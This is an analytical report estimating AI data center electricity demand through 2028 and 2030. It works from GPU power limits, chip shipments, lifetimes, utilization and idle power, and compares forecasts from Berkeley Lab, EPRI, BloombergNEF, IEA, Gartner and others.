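Operators often benefit from setting a GPU's power limit below its rating. The last few hundred watts add little speed, partly because some of the work depends on memory or the network instead of the GPU's arithmetic. In Meta's simulations of AI training, cutting a GB200 GPU from 1,200 W to 1,000 W reduced its performance by 5% and its power by 17%. At 900 W, performance was 12% lower than at 1,200 W. Lower limits also start to slow the memory, and at 800 W its bandwidth was 15% lower.

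A company with a fixed power supply can install more GPUs by limiting the power each one draws. Meta's engineers calculated that the 150 MW they had for computing could supply 86,000 GPUs limited to 960 W, compared with 74,000 at full power, and that the larger cluster would do about 11% more work. Network switch limits kept the actual number to about 83,000. Once the cluster was running, Meta measured some spare power and raised the limit to 1,020 W. It also wrote software that lowers the limit only when a switchboard gets within 3% of its capacity.

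Nvidia now sells this approach as a feature. It calls the highest power setting MaxP and the most efficient one MaxQ, and offers software that moves unused power between racks. Nvidia says the settings and software together allow up to 40% more GPUs for the same site power. That best case requires a building designed for 45°C coolant and works better for inference (running finished models for users) than for training. Nvidia recommends sizing the wiring and cooling at each rack for MaxP, but the building's water loop only for MaxQ. A data center built that way could not cool all its GPUs at full power at once, so multiplying their ratings by 2.5 would overstate its power needs.

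Nvidia's figures for the Portsmouth campus imply 2.8 kW per GPU. A Vera Rubin GPU at its highest power setting needs 3.15 kW in the rack alone, so Nvidia is probably assuming either lower power limits or GPUs that draw less.

The effect of lower power limits on a forecast depends on what is scarce. If chips are scarce, lower limits reduce total power demand. Meta's 83,000 GPUs share 180 MW, and at that rate the million chips in the running example would need 2.2 GW instead of 2.4 GW. If electricity is scarce, operators use every megawatt they have and buy more chips, so total demand doesn't fall. Ardestani and colleagues believe that power has already overtaken the supply of accelerators as the main limit on AI.

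### Why efficiency hasn't reduced the total

Newer chips do more work per watt. Meta's 150 MW could have powered 108,000 H100 GPUs or 86,000 GB200s, and the GB200s would do 1.9 times as much work. Each new generation would cut companies' electricity use if they kept buying the same amount of computing, but they have bought much more each year. Smith and colleagues conclude that growth in demand has more than offset the efficiency gains.

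OpenAI had 0.6 GW of capacity at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW a year later, according to company figures cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. These figures probably measure IT power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew over the same year from the equivalent of 384,000 H100s to 1.74 million. Computing capacity grew about 4.5-fold while power grew about 3.2-fold, so each watt delivered roughly 40% more computing.

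## From shipped chips to electricity actually drawn

A million GB200 GPUs in an efficient data center need up to 2.5 GW when all of them are installed and running at full power. The actual load on the grid is lower because some shipped chips have no data center to go into yet, older ones have been retired, others are abroad, and those in use are idle for part of the day.

### The wait between delivery and switch-on

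Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes to work about three months after its sale. Similarly, Amazon's managers say the company typically buys servers and network equipment "a few months" before a data center opens (Bryant, 2026, *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*). The 27–32 GW that Nvidia and Broadcom may ship worldwide in 2027 averages 7–8 GW a quarter. If shipments in 2028 are at least as large, a three-month delay means that at least 7–8 GW of the equipment shipped by the end of that year won't be drawing power yet.

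The wait gets longer when a site has no electricity. Redmondmag's *Generation AI* (2025) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned on a podcast in late 2025 of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" and said he already had that problem. He lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for equipment.

A year later Amazon was keeping racks in warehouses. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) relays a Business Insider story about internal emails from AWS. AWS used to take ownership of racks only when they reached a data center, but now does so earlier to secure hardware before competitors do. It expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks this way in August and roughly $3 billion worth each month after that. 龙's fuller account of the story on the Chinese financial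 news site Wallstreetcn, *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, reports that some destination sites had room for more racks but too little electricity to turn them on. Amazon's spokesperson called storing the racks "best business practice".

At Nvidia's rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt for this generation, $3 billion a month equals 0.12 GW. If every rack Amazon received early between August and December were still in storage, they would amount to about 0.7 GW. The actual figure is probably lower, since Amazon also pays the server makers' markup and has presumably installed some of the racks. Nvidia ships about 4 GW a quarter, and Amazon already operates 13.9 GW of US data centers, according to the research firm Cleanview. Chips in storage are therefore a small part of the total so far, at least at the one company whose figures have leaked.

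They could become a larger part by 2028. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote this autumn that there are "more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them", and Bryant reports that half of the large data center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October. 卜 writes in *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用* that Nvidia's latest financial filing named shortages of land, power, buildings and capital as possible limits on its results. Oracle's 1.3 GW project in Wisconsin may not get full power until October 2028, or until the spring of 2029 in a bad case.

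Rental prices also suggest that chips with power to run them are scarce. Renting a B200, a Blackwell GPU, cost $6.01 an hour in October, about 40% more than in January and close to its record high. A surplus of usable chips would have pushed the price down.

As long as every chip can be plugged in, load follows shipments by a few months. Once there isn't enough power for every chip, shipments no longer predict load, because load grows only as fast as new power becomes available and the extra chips go into storage.

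### How long chips stay in service

Smith and colleagues keep a running count of the servers in US data centers:

installed base = last year's installed base + this year's shipments − shipments from L years ago

L is the average lifetime, set at 5 years for servers with accelerators, following what IDC and Omdia report for today's stock, and at 5.7 years for ordinary servers. On that basis, US data centers go from 4.2 million accelerated servers in 2024 to nearly 19 million AI servers in 2030, though the 2030 figure includes some AI servers without accelerators.

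The evidence on chip lifetimes conflicts. The lower estimates come from reports of high early failure rates and from an unnamed Google architect who gave GPUs one to three years. But Google says its eight-year-old TPUs are fully used, and Goldman Sachs observed in October that even A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, still earn good rents. Both can be true, according to an engineer who advised Berkeley Lab, because servers may leave a training cluster after a few years and keep working in a secondary one. Smith and colleagues test a four-year average and allow 5.5 years in their highest case.

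With shipments held constant, a shorter server lifetime lowers the electricity estimate. A four-year lifetime reduces the number of AI servers in 2030 from nearly 19 million to 16 million, and total data center electricity use by 9%. It would also remove 2024 shipments, about 5 million GPUs by IDC's figures, from the 2028 count. If those were all H100s, at 1.7 kW each with cooling, they would account for nearly 9 GW of site power.

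That load disappears only if the owner leaves the space empty. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, suggests that companies short of power could replace older chips in existing data centers with Nvidia's newest ones. A 100 MW building can run about 59,000 H100s or 23,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, drawing 100 MW either way. The swap needs no new grid connection, though the owner may have to refit the cooling. Because power is so scarce now, the four-year case probably understates the load.

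### Which country the chips are in

Most chip sales forecasts cover the whole world, but a grid serves one country or region. Smith and colleagues assign all the custom chips in IDC's figures to the United States because they found no data on how many are abroad.

Their results allow a rough estimate of the error. Adding 15% more custom chips raises US data center use in 2030 by about 15 TWh, so removing 45% of them should lower that use by about 45 TWh, or 7%. That is probably near the upper limit of the error, because Amazon, Google and Meta have much of their capacity in the United States.

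The 45% comes from Morgan Stanley, which recently cut its forecast of the US share of world computing capacity from 60% to 55%, according to 李's *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”* for Wallstreetcn. The cut lowers any US estimate based on world shipments by a twelfth. The United States would get 15–18 GW, instead of 16–19 GW, of the 27–32 GW that Nvidia and Broadcom may ship in 2027. Slow permitting in Europe and political risk in the Middle East limit how much more capacity can move abroad.

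A country's share of computing capacity can also differ from its share of power demand. Countries that rely on less efficient chips use more electricity for the same computing, so the US share of the world's AI power demand may be below 55%.

### How hard the chips work

For the servers that are in place and switched on, Smith and colleagues calculate average power as follows:

average power = operating power × utilization + idle power × (1 − utilization)

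Operating power is what a server draws at full load, and idle power is what it draws when it is on but has no work to do. Utilization here is the server's average over a year.

This example uses a server rated at 10 kW and assumes for now that it draws its full rating when busy. Berkeley Lab sets idle power at 20% of the rating, or 2 kW. For inference, the lab assumes 20% utilization by 2030, which gives an average of 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 kW, or 36% of the rating. The server uses almost half of that electricity while idle. For training, the lab assumes 80% utilization, which gives 10 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 8.4 kW, or 84%.

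Training and inference servers have different utilization rates, so the split between them matters. Smith and colleagues, relying on Omdia, assume that training took about 35% of AI server power in 2024 and will take roughly 20% in 2030. Interpolating linearly gives 25% for 2028. At that share, average utilization is 35%, and the average server draws 48% of its rated power.

The 20% figure for inference is the weakest of these inputs. The lab's previous report, from 2024, assumed 40%. Several industry experts then told the researchers that this was too high, because companies size their inference systems for peak demand and leave much of the equipment underused the rest of the time. Nobody has published measurements that would settle the matter.

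The 20% figure may be too low for 2028. Companies that cannot get enough powered chips have a strong incentive to fill quiet hours with work that can wait, such as processing large batches of documents or running training jobs. High GPU rental prices don't prove that they do this, because a customer can rent a GPU around the clock and leave it idle most of the time. Similarly, Google's claim that its old TPUs are fully used may only mean that customers have reserved them all.

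### What meters on real servers show

The measurements behind the formula come mainly from one server. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues metered a machine with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory for *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024). The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kW.

| What the server was doing | Average GPU utilization | Median power | Share of rating |
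|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.86 kW | 18% |
| Training an image classifier, small batches | 36% | 4.68 kW | 46% |
| Training an image classifier, large batches | 77% | 6.26 kW | 61% |
| Training a language model | 93% | 7.92 kW | 78% |
| Stress test of GPUs and ordinary processors | 100% | 8.43 kW | 83% |

Power draw peaked at only 8.48 kW, even in the stress test, which pushed every part of the server as hard as the researchers could. The GPUs were probably close to their 700 W ratings, as H100s were in the stress tests on the Kestrel supercomputer. Eight of them would draw about 5.6 kW, leaving about 2.9 kW for the rest of the server. The server's rating allows 4.6 kW for those other parts, so they account for most of the gap between the rating and the measured peak.

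A single server might behave differently from one in a large cluster, where machines exchange data. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) added public benchmark data from runs on up to 64 servers of the same type. Training a version of GPT-3 on 64 servers drew an average of 7.67 kW per server, close to the 7.79 kW that the Brookhaven machine averaged on its language model. No training run averaged more than 76% of the rating. Estimates that used the rating were off by 27–37%, compared with about 11% for a model fitted to the measurements.

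The Brookhaven data also allow a check on the formula. At 36% utilization and 20% idle power, the formula predicts a draw of 49% of the rating if a busy server reaches its full rating, and 43% if it reaches only the 83% measured in the stress test. The measured draw was 46%, which agrees well with the formula, although the software that reports GPU utilization measures something slightly different from the computing work in Berkeley Lab's definition.

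Newer servers may draw closer to their rated power. The equipment around the GPUs accounts for 45% of the rated power in an H100 server, but 35% in a GB200 rack. If that equipment again drew only about 60% of its rating, a busy GB200 rack would draw about 87% of its rated power. The 36% and 84% above are therefore somewhat high for any real server, but less so for the racks companies are buying now.

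### The dispute over idle power

Idle power strongly affects the total because inference servers idle so much. The Brookhaven measurement supports an idle power of 20% of a server's rating, and a hardware architect at a major chip company confirmed that ratio to Berkeley Lab. Other experts told the lab that it could reach 50% in commercial data centers, where operators may change the factory settings to keep servers ready so that users don't have to wait while chips speed up. At 50% idle power, an inference server with 20% utilization would average 60% of its rating instead of 36%.

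Measurements from this year explain part of the difference. *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) reports that a GPU kept ready for inference draws 26–67 W more than one with nothing loaded, and that model size has almost no effect. For an eight-GPU server that is 0.2–0.5 kW, which would raise the Brookhaven machine's idle power from 18% of its rating to at most 23%. Reaching 50% would take much more aggressive settings. Operators could easily save this power, because a software option from Nvidia removes nearly all of the extra draw and adds only about 150 milliseconds to the first request after an idle spell.

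The Uptime Institute's *GPU power management is a work in progress* (2025) lists high idle power and low utilization among the common problems of GPU servers. The evidence so far suggests a fleet average somewhat above 20% and well below 50%, so the 30% in Smith and colleagues' sensitivity case is a sensible upper estimate.

### A million chips over a year

The table below shows the average load of the million GB200 GPUs. It applies the formula to the 1.83 GW of racks, assumes the 0.25 GW of storage and switches outside the racks run constantly, and uses Berkeley Lab's year-round PUE of 1.14. It also assumes operating power equals rated power, which makes every row slightly high.

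| Use of the chips | Rack power, share of rating | Average site load | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference only | 36% | 1.0 GW | 9 TWh |
| Training only | 84% | 2.0 GW | 18 TWh |
| Mix for 2028, idle power 20% | 48% | 1.3 GW | 11 TWh |
| Mix for 2028, idle power 50% | 68% | 1.7 GW | 15 TWh |

Running at the full 2.5 GW all year would use 22 TWh, twice what the 2028 mix would use. Uncertainty about idle power alone amounts to 0.4 GW per million chips.

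Epoch AI's estimate for large AI sites implies an average of 1.5–2.0 GW, more than Berkeley Lab's assumptions do. This may be partly because Epoch tracks the biggest campuses, where companies do much of their training, while Berkeley Lab averages over all the AI servers in the country.

A planner needs to know the load in the busiest hours, which lies between the average and the full site power. With a load factor of 85%, the middle of the range that Bertolacini and colleagues give, an average load of 1.3 GW would peak at about 1.5 GW. But if inference servers run at 20% utilization because companies size them for the busiest moments, the load at those moments should be much closer to the full 2.5 GW, and the load factor should be nearer 50%. Both claims can hold only if servers in the same building rarely get busy at the same time. The site would then have nearly 1 GW of capacity that it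 never uses, and a company short of power would have a strong reason to use it for more chips, as Meta did when it installed more GPUs than its site could run at full power.

### Berkeley Lab's results

Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. In their reference case, use rises by 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, reaching 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8% of US electricity use. Data centers would account for about a third of the growth in US electricity demand from 2024 to 2030.

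The reference case uses the most recent shipment data and the lab's preferred values for everything else. The other cases change one or two inputs at a time, except for the last two rows, which combine the lowest or highest value of every input:

| Case | What changes | Use in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 649 TWh | – |
| Consolidated deployment | 15% fewer accelerators | 578 TWh | −11% |
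| High ASIC | 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| Low accelerator lifetime | 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh | −9% |
| High inference energy | Idle power 30% and inference utilization 30%, instead of 20% each | 782 TWh | +21% |
| Lowest combination | All inputs low, training utilization 75% | 521 TWh | −20% |
| Highest combination | All inputs high, training utilization 85%, lifetime 5.5 years | 843 TWh | +30% |

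Idle power and inference utilization, the two inputs with the least measured data, cause the largest change. Smith and colleagues present the range of 521–843 TWh as a stress test and don't expect every input to reach its extreme at once. Applying the same percentages to 2028 would give roughly 370–600 TWh, but this is only an approximation because the gap between the cases presumably widens with time.

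### From terawatt-hours to connections

Dividing 464 TWh by 8.76 gives an average load of 53 GW in 2028. The grid capacity needed to supply that load depends on the next assumption, on which analysts differ widely.

E3's *Load Growth Is Here to Stay but Are Data Centers* (2024) converts energy into capacity with a load factor of 86%, which would turn 53 GW into a peak of about 62 GW. Utilities assume a 96% load factor for new large customers, according to a Grid Strategies analysis summarized in Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using 'unrealistically high load factors'*. That would put the peak at only 55 GW. John Wilson, a vice president at Grid Strategies, called the assumption unrealistic because even AI data centers need downtime for maintenance.

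Berkeley Lab instead estimates interconnection capacity, assuming that average draw is 50% of that capacity. Its figure for 2030 is 148 GW, and the same method gives 44 GW for 2024 and 106 GW for 2028, so developers would need about 62 GW of new connections between 2024 and 2028.

For the 50%, Smith and colleagues cite the energy researcher Tyler Norris. He argued in July 2025 that the limited data show many data centers using about half of their capacity, far below the 90% or more that people in the industry often quote. Norris attributed the gap partly to confusion between load factor and capacity utilization. He also gave physical reasons, including uneven workloads, redundant equipment, maintenance and chips that rarely reach their rated power.

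Berkeley Lab attributes the low figure mainly to redundancy and maintenance. But in the example of a million chips, the 2028 mix draws 1.3 GW from a site built for 2.5 GW, which is 52% use before the developer adds any margin or spare equipment to its request. If low server use and generous margins both apply, average use of the connection should be below 50%, and 106 GW would be too low for 2028. If average use really is about 50%, either the servers are used more heavily than the model assumes or developers request little more than their sites can draw. The data are not yet enough to tell which of these possibilities is true, and AI sites that open by 2028 may differ from the older data centers behind the 50% figure.

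In the high inference energy case, the lab leaves the 2030 connections at 148 GW because the equipment is the same, but average use of the connections rises to 60% because the servers run harder. Uncertainty about how hard the servers run therefore has a large effect on fuel and emissions but little on the size of the connections. It still matters to the grid if busier servers raise the load at the peak hour.

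### What the model leaves out

Smith and colleagues say they don't model changes in supply chains, regulation or grid power availability. Their 464 TWh is the electricity the forecast chips would use if every site had enough power. It includes any chips still in a warehouse in 2028 as if they were running.

The published formula also multiplies the whole installed base, including chips shipped during the year, by 8,760 hours, so a chip that ships in December counts as if it had run since January. This overstates the energy used during 2028, when a large part of the fleet will be new. The error is smaller for the load at the end of 2028, since most of that year's chips should be running by then. The 53 GW is therefore a better estimate of average load around the end of the year than of average load over the whole year.

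The estimate is probably too low for the chips manufacturers now expect to sell, because it predates Nvidia's latest guidance and makes little allowance for Vera Rubin's higher power draw.

Smith and colleagues exclude cryptocurrency mining and on-site power plants, even though some data centers may build their own supply and never connect to the grid. They estimate annual totals but not how demand varies by hour or season. They recommend research on that variation and on how far data centers could shift their work to other times.

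## Estimates of data center demand in 2028

Applying the same steps to the manufacturers' latest guidance gives an estimate of the AI fleet in service at the end of 2028.

### The fleet at the end of 2028

Chips take about three months to go into service, so the fleet running at the end of 2028 will consist of chips sold by September 2028. The vendors' gigawatt figures are a better starting point than IDC's older unit counts.

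By Epoch AI's count, chips sold through 2025 have a total rated power of about 12 GW. Owners will have retired some of them by the end of 2028. If chips last five years, everything sold before 2024 will be gone. That removes about 2.7 GW, assuming the 3.85 million data center GPUs shipped in 2023 (London Economics International, *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections*, 2025) all had the H100's 700 W rating. If chips last four years, the roughly 5 million GPUs from 2024 will also be gone, removing another 3.5 GW.

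For 2026, Nvidia's revenue implies about 15 GW of equipment. The table below adds 5 GW for custom chips, an assumption equal to half of what Broadcom expects to supply in 2027. For 2027, equipment from Nvidia and Broadcom totals 27–32 GW. For 2028, the table assumes nine months of sales at the 2027 rate.

The low case treats the vendors' gigawatts as site power, retires chips after four years and multiplies the rated power of the older chips by 2.1. The high case treats them as IT power, adds 40% for cooling and electrical losses, retires chips after five years and uses Epoch's multiplier of 2.5 for the older chips.

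The US share is 55% in the low case, following Morgan Stanley. The high case uses 64%, from a chip-sales scenario in BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) that places 207 of 325 GW in the United States. The share could be even higher, since a site-by-site inventory in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) found that the United States had 67% of the world's AI-oriented data center capacity in 2024.

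| Site power at the end of 2028 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold through 2025 and still in service | 12 GW | 23 GW |
| Chips sold in 2026 | 20 GW | 28 GW |
| Chips sold in 2027 | 27 GW | 45 GW |
| Chips sold January–September 2028 | 20 GW | 34 GW |
| World | 79 GW | 130 GW |
| United States | 44 GW | 83 GW |

The world total equals 32 to 52 blocks of a million GB200 GPUs at 2.5 GW each.

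The US total depends most on what the vendors mean by a gigawatt. Relative to the high case, treating their figures as site power lowers the US total by 19 GW. Cutting the US share to 55% lowers it by 12 GW, the smaller 2027 shipments by 8 GW, the four-year life by 6 GW and the lower multiplier for old chips by 2 GW. The treatment of old chips matters so little because chips sold after 2025 make up more than four-fifths of either world total. If cooling and losses added only 20%, as in efficient hyperscale buildings, the definition of a gigawatt would change the US total by about 10 GW, roughly as much as the US share does. Nvidia and Broadcom could remove this uncertainty by publishing a definition.

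Sales in 2028 are the least certain input. If they grew by 50% instead of staying flat, the US total would rise by 6 GW in the low case and 11 GW in the high case. From 2026 on, the table leaves out AMD's chips and the custom chips Broadcom doesn't make, which lowers its estimates. It also assumes that every chip will be installed in a building with power, which raises them.

These figures cover AI accelerators and the equipment around them, but not ordinary servers. *Powering Intelligence* (Blanford, Wilson et al., 2026), a brief from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, estimates that US data centers had 35–44 GW of IT capacity in 2024. EPRI (2026) estimates that AI accounts for 15–25% of data center electricity use. If AI's share of capacity is similar, the rest of the sector had 26–37 GW. That part is growing slowly. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects electricity use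 by the world's conventional servers to rise from 193 TWh in 2025 to 200 TWh in 2027. All US data centers would then need roughly 70–120 GW at the end of 2028, and somewhat more with cooling for the ordinary servers.

### Forecasts that start from chips

Berkeley Lab's forecast starts from chips, and its cases for 2030 range from 521 to 843 TWh. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (January 2025), RAND, a US policy research institute, extrapolated the growth in chip supply and concluded that the world's AI data centers would need 68 GW in 2027.

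That forecast of 68 GW has held up well, although extrapolating an exponential trend is a crude method. If anything, the forecast now looks slightly low, since the method behind the table above gives 65–92 GW worldwide for the end of 2027, before retirements.

BloombergNEF built its chip scenario from a sales forecast by Bloomberg Intelligence. It calls the result an upper bound because the scenario assumes that only chip supply limits construction. The scenario adds 207 GW in the United States between 2023 and 2033. Utility Dive (2026) reports the 207 GW as total US demand in 2033, but BloombergNEF describes it as an addition, and the firm's main forecast is consistent with this. The scenario is 63 GW above the main forecast, which therefore adds 144 GW by 2033. Interpolating the main forecast between 2030 and 2035 gives about 164 GW installed in 2033, so about 20 GW would have existed at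 the start of the period.

### Forecasts that start from construction projects

The other common method lists data centers that companies are building or planning and estimates how many will open. Xie and colleagues write the calculation out in full. In simplified form:

electricity per year = 8,760 hours × planned IT power × completion factor × ramp-up × load factor × PUE

The completion factor depends on how far the project has progressed. The ramp-up term accounts for operators filling a building gradually. If filling takes four years, a site counts for a quarter of its full load in its first year and half in its second.

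For example, a site announced at 500 MW of IT power for 2027 might have a completion factor of 75%, a four-year ramp-up that reaches 50% in 2028, a load factor of 80% and a PUE of 1.2 (all illustrative values). It would contribute an average of 500 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.2 = 180 MW in 2028, just over a third of the announced figure. EPRI advises treating announced megawatts as a sign of planned projects, not as a forecast of peak load.

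EPRI's three scenarios differ only in how many projects companies finish by 2030:

| Scenario | Projects under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Data centers' share of US electricity, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | – | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The resulting range for 2030 is 56–132 GW of IT capacity and 380–790 TWh of electricity use, about 60% higher than EPRI projected in 2024. Together, the capacity and energy ranges imply that data centers will use more of their capacity. Their average power draw, including cooling, was 50–58% of IT capacity in 2024 and would be 68–77% in 2030, assuming the low capacity figure goes with the low energy figure and the high with the high. Berkeley Lab's low estimates for inference servers suggest the opposite.

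Blanford and colleagues say their range roughly matches Berkeley Lab's December 2024 projections through 2028. Berkeley Lab projected 325–580 TWh for 2028, and its new reference case of 464 TWh is near the middle of that range. The agreement is encouraging because one team counted chips and the other counted buildings, but it is a weak test because the top of the range is about 80% above the bottom.

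BloombergNEF's main forecast, from July 2026, is that installed US capacity will grow from 47 GW at the end of 2025 to 118 GW in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. Its database now includes over 70 projects of at least a gigawatt, a size its analysts considered large a year ago. Its chip scenario reaches about 160 GW in 2030, 42 GW more than the main forecast. BloombergNEF attributes this gap between chips and buildings to energy constraints, but the gap could also close if, for example, owners replace old chips sooner, ship more of them abroad or buy fewer.

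### World totals, and the forecasts side by side

The IEA and Gartner publish global figures. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data center electricity use will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, with use at AI-focused data centers tripling. The agency thinks shortages make the more aggressive near-term cases less likely, including a shortage of high-bandwidth memory that it expects to last at least through the end of 2027. Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA's annual outlook, published this November, projects about 1,000 TWh for 2030.

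Gartner forecasts higher demand, at 565 TWh in 2026, 702 TWh in 2027 and over 1,200 TWh in 2030. It also expects capacity to rise from 104 GW in 2025 to 290 GW in 2030. Together, its demand and capacity figures imply average use of about half the capacity in both years, the same ratio Berkeley Lab assumes for grid connections.

Of these organizations, only Berkeley Lab has published a figure for 2028. For the others, the fifth column below gives estimates that assume steady percentage growth between the published years.

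| Forecast | Region | Unit | Published figure | Steady growth gives for 2028 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | US | Electricity used | 464 TWh in 2028, 649 TWh in 2030 | – | Chip and server shipments |
| RAND | World, AI only | Data center power | 68 GW in 2027 | – | Trend in chip supply |
| Blanford and colleagues | US | Electricity used | 380–790 TWh in 2030 | 300–490 TWh | Projects, weighted by stage |
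| Blanford and colleagues | US | IT capacity | 56–132 GW in 2030 | 50–88 GW | Projects, weighted by stage |
| BloombergNEF, main forecast | US | Installed capacity | 118 GW in 2030 | 82 GW | Projects |
| BloombergNEF, chip scenario | US | Installed capacity | 160 GW in 2030 | 98 GW | Chip sales |
| IEA | World | Electricity used | 950 TWh in 2030 | 730 TWh | Own model, allowing for bottlenecks |
| Gartner | World | Electricity used | Over 1,200 TWh in 2030 | 840 TWh | Own model, by server type |

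BloombergNEF's estimates of 82 and 98 GW both fall within the 70–120 GW range estimated above. The energy estimates are less consistent. Berkeley Lab's 464 TWh for the United States would be 55% of Gartner's world total in 2028 and 64% of the IEA's. The US share of the IEA's total was about 48% in 2025, and a rise to 64% in three years is hard to believe when Morgan Stanley is cutting its estimate of the US share. Either Berkeley Lab's figure is too high or the IEA's is too low. The IEA's is more likely to be wrong, because Nvidia keeps raising its guidance.

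### How the forecasts have changed

BloombergNEF has raised its 2035 forecast of US data center demand twice in fifteen months. In December 2025 it forecast 106 GW, 36% more than in April, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). The current forecast is 194 GW, two and a half times the implied April figure of about 78 GW. The latest increase came mainly from another 101 GW of announced projects, the kind of evidence most open to inflation.

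However, US data center capacity in 2025 also exceeded some forecasts, by 11–20%. At the end of the year, it was 16% higher than BloombergNEF had forecast. In Texas, the firm had expected 7.4 GW and now estimates 8.9 GW. S&P Global (2026) estimates that the grid supplied 64.4 GW to US data centers in 2025, compared with the 58 GW its analysts had forecast that June. Its total is higher than BloombergNEF's partly because it includes bitcoin and other crypto mining.

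Gartner has missed in the other direction. Gartner (2024) expected new AI servers to need 500 TWh a year in 2027, but its June 2026 forecast for AI servers in that year is 258 TWh. The older forecast implies about 190 TWh for 2023, twice what Gartner now estimates for 2025, so it probably included more equipment or started from a base that was much too high. Gartner's forecast of total data center demand in 2030 has risen, from 980 TWh in Gartner (2025) to over 200 TWh more seven months later.

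BloombergNEF's analysts told Utility Dive that forecasts of data center demand in 2030 still differ by about 100 GW for the United States alone. S&P, for instance, expects demand to pass 180 GW. Estimates for 2028 should differ less because most of the data centers that will open by then are already under construction.

### Working backward from grid forecasts to chips

The calculation can also run in reverse. London Economics International, a consultancy, added up what US grid operators and utilities expected data centers to need, and asked how many chips that would take. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which commissioned the analysis, wanted to know whether utilities were planning too many power plants. The analysis, dated July 2025, has four steps:

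1. Add up the published forecasts. They covered 77% of the US power sector, and where an operator gave a range the consultants took the low end. Demand rises from just under 9 GW in 2024 to 65 GW in 2030, or 57 GW of growth over six years.
2. Estimate the power per chip. Computing takes 59% of a data center's energy in this model and cooling adds a PUE of 1.2. The rating of a chip grows by about 3% a year. The result is a little over 1,500 W per chip in 2025 and over 1,750 W in 2030.
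3. Divide the yearly growth in demand by the power per chip. The answer averages 5.8 million new chips a year in the United States.
4. Compare that with world production. The consultants began with the 3.85 million GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023 and let output grow by an average of 10.7% a year, to 7.9 million in 2030.

World production over the six years could then support 63 GW of new data centers, and meeting the US forecasts would take 57 GW of that, more than 90%. The United States buys only about half of the world's chips, so London Economics concluded that utilities were expecting more data centers than the available chips could fill.

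London Economics' reasoning is sound and a useful check on any forecast of electricity demand, but its inputs are out of date. Its figures imply that the whole industry will ship about 10 GW of equipment in 2027, while Nvidia and Broadcom alone may ship 27–32 GW. Shipments in 2026 and 2027 would total 47–52 GW, about four-fifths of what London Economics allowed for six years.

One error is in the number of chips, because the 10.7% growth rate came from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, including sales revenue and total wafer capacity. AI chip production can grow much faster than that by taking factory capacity from phones and other products. IDC counted just over 7 million accelerators in 2024, while London Economics' growth rate gives 4.6 million. Part of the difference is that London Economics left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs. IDC expects growth of about 18% a year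 through 2030 even when it counts in B300-equivalents. Electricity figures suggest a faster rise in shipments. In Gartner's forecast, AI servers' electricity use rose by 43 TWh in 2025 and rises by 80 TWh in 2026, nearly twice as much.

The larger error is probably in the power per chip. The formula gives the published 1,500 and 1,750 W if it starts from the H100's 700 W, so the model extrapolates from a 2023 chip with small yearly increases. A Vera Rubin GPU needs about 4.3 kW of site power, well over twice the model's figure for 2030. At 4.3 kW per chip, the 9.5 GW of yearly growth would take 2.2 million chips instead of 5.8 million.

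The test gives the opposite result with current figures. If the industry ships 20 GW in 2026 and then stays at the 2027 rate through 2030, it will supply 128–148 GW over those five years. The 57 GW in the US forecasts would take 39–45% of that, less than the country's likely share. BloombergNEF's main forecast, which adds 71 GW between 2025 and 2030, would take 48–55%, also a plausible share. Growth from S&P's own 2025 figure to its forecast of 180 GW would take 78–91%, so the London Economics objection applies to that forecast unless shipments keep growing after 2027.

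In July 2025, London Economics compared chips with planned data centers and found that there seemed to be too few chips. A year later, BloombergNEF found too few data centers for the expected chips, with a shortfall of 63 GW in 2033.

### Requests for data centers that nobody will build

London Economics also argues, independently of chip supply, that developers can request power for the same data center from several utilities. Requests cost little, the wait for a connection is long, and a developer who applies to several utilities can choose the fastest. A manager at PJM told a conference that data center companies "are pitching the same data centers in different locations". PJM cannot check whether a project in one utility's territory also appears in another's. A former Google engineering director estimated that there are five to ten times as many requests as data centers under construction.

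A customer is not really committed until it signs a service agreement, usually after the utility has worked out the cost and date of the connection. Among the utilities that London Economics examined, customers must pay for a minimum of 50–85% of the capacity they reserve, for periods from one year to a proposed 30. Many of the requests behind current load forecasts have no contract yet. Utilities discount these early requests, but they have little history for judging how many will drop out. Utilities that own power plants also earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have little reason to be skeptical.

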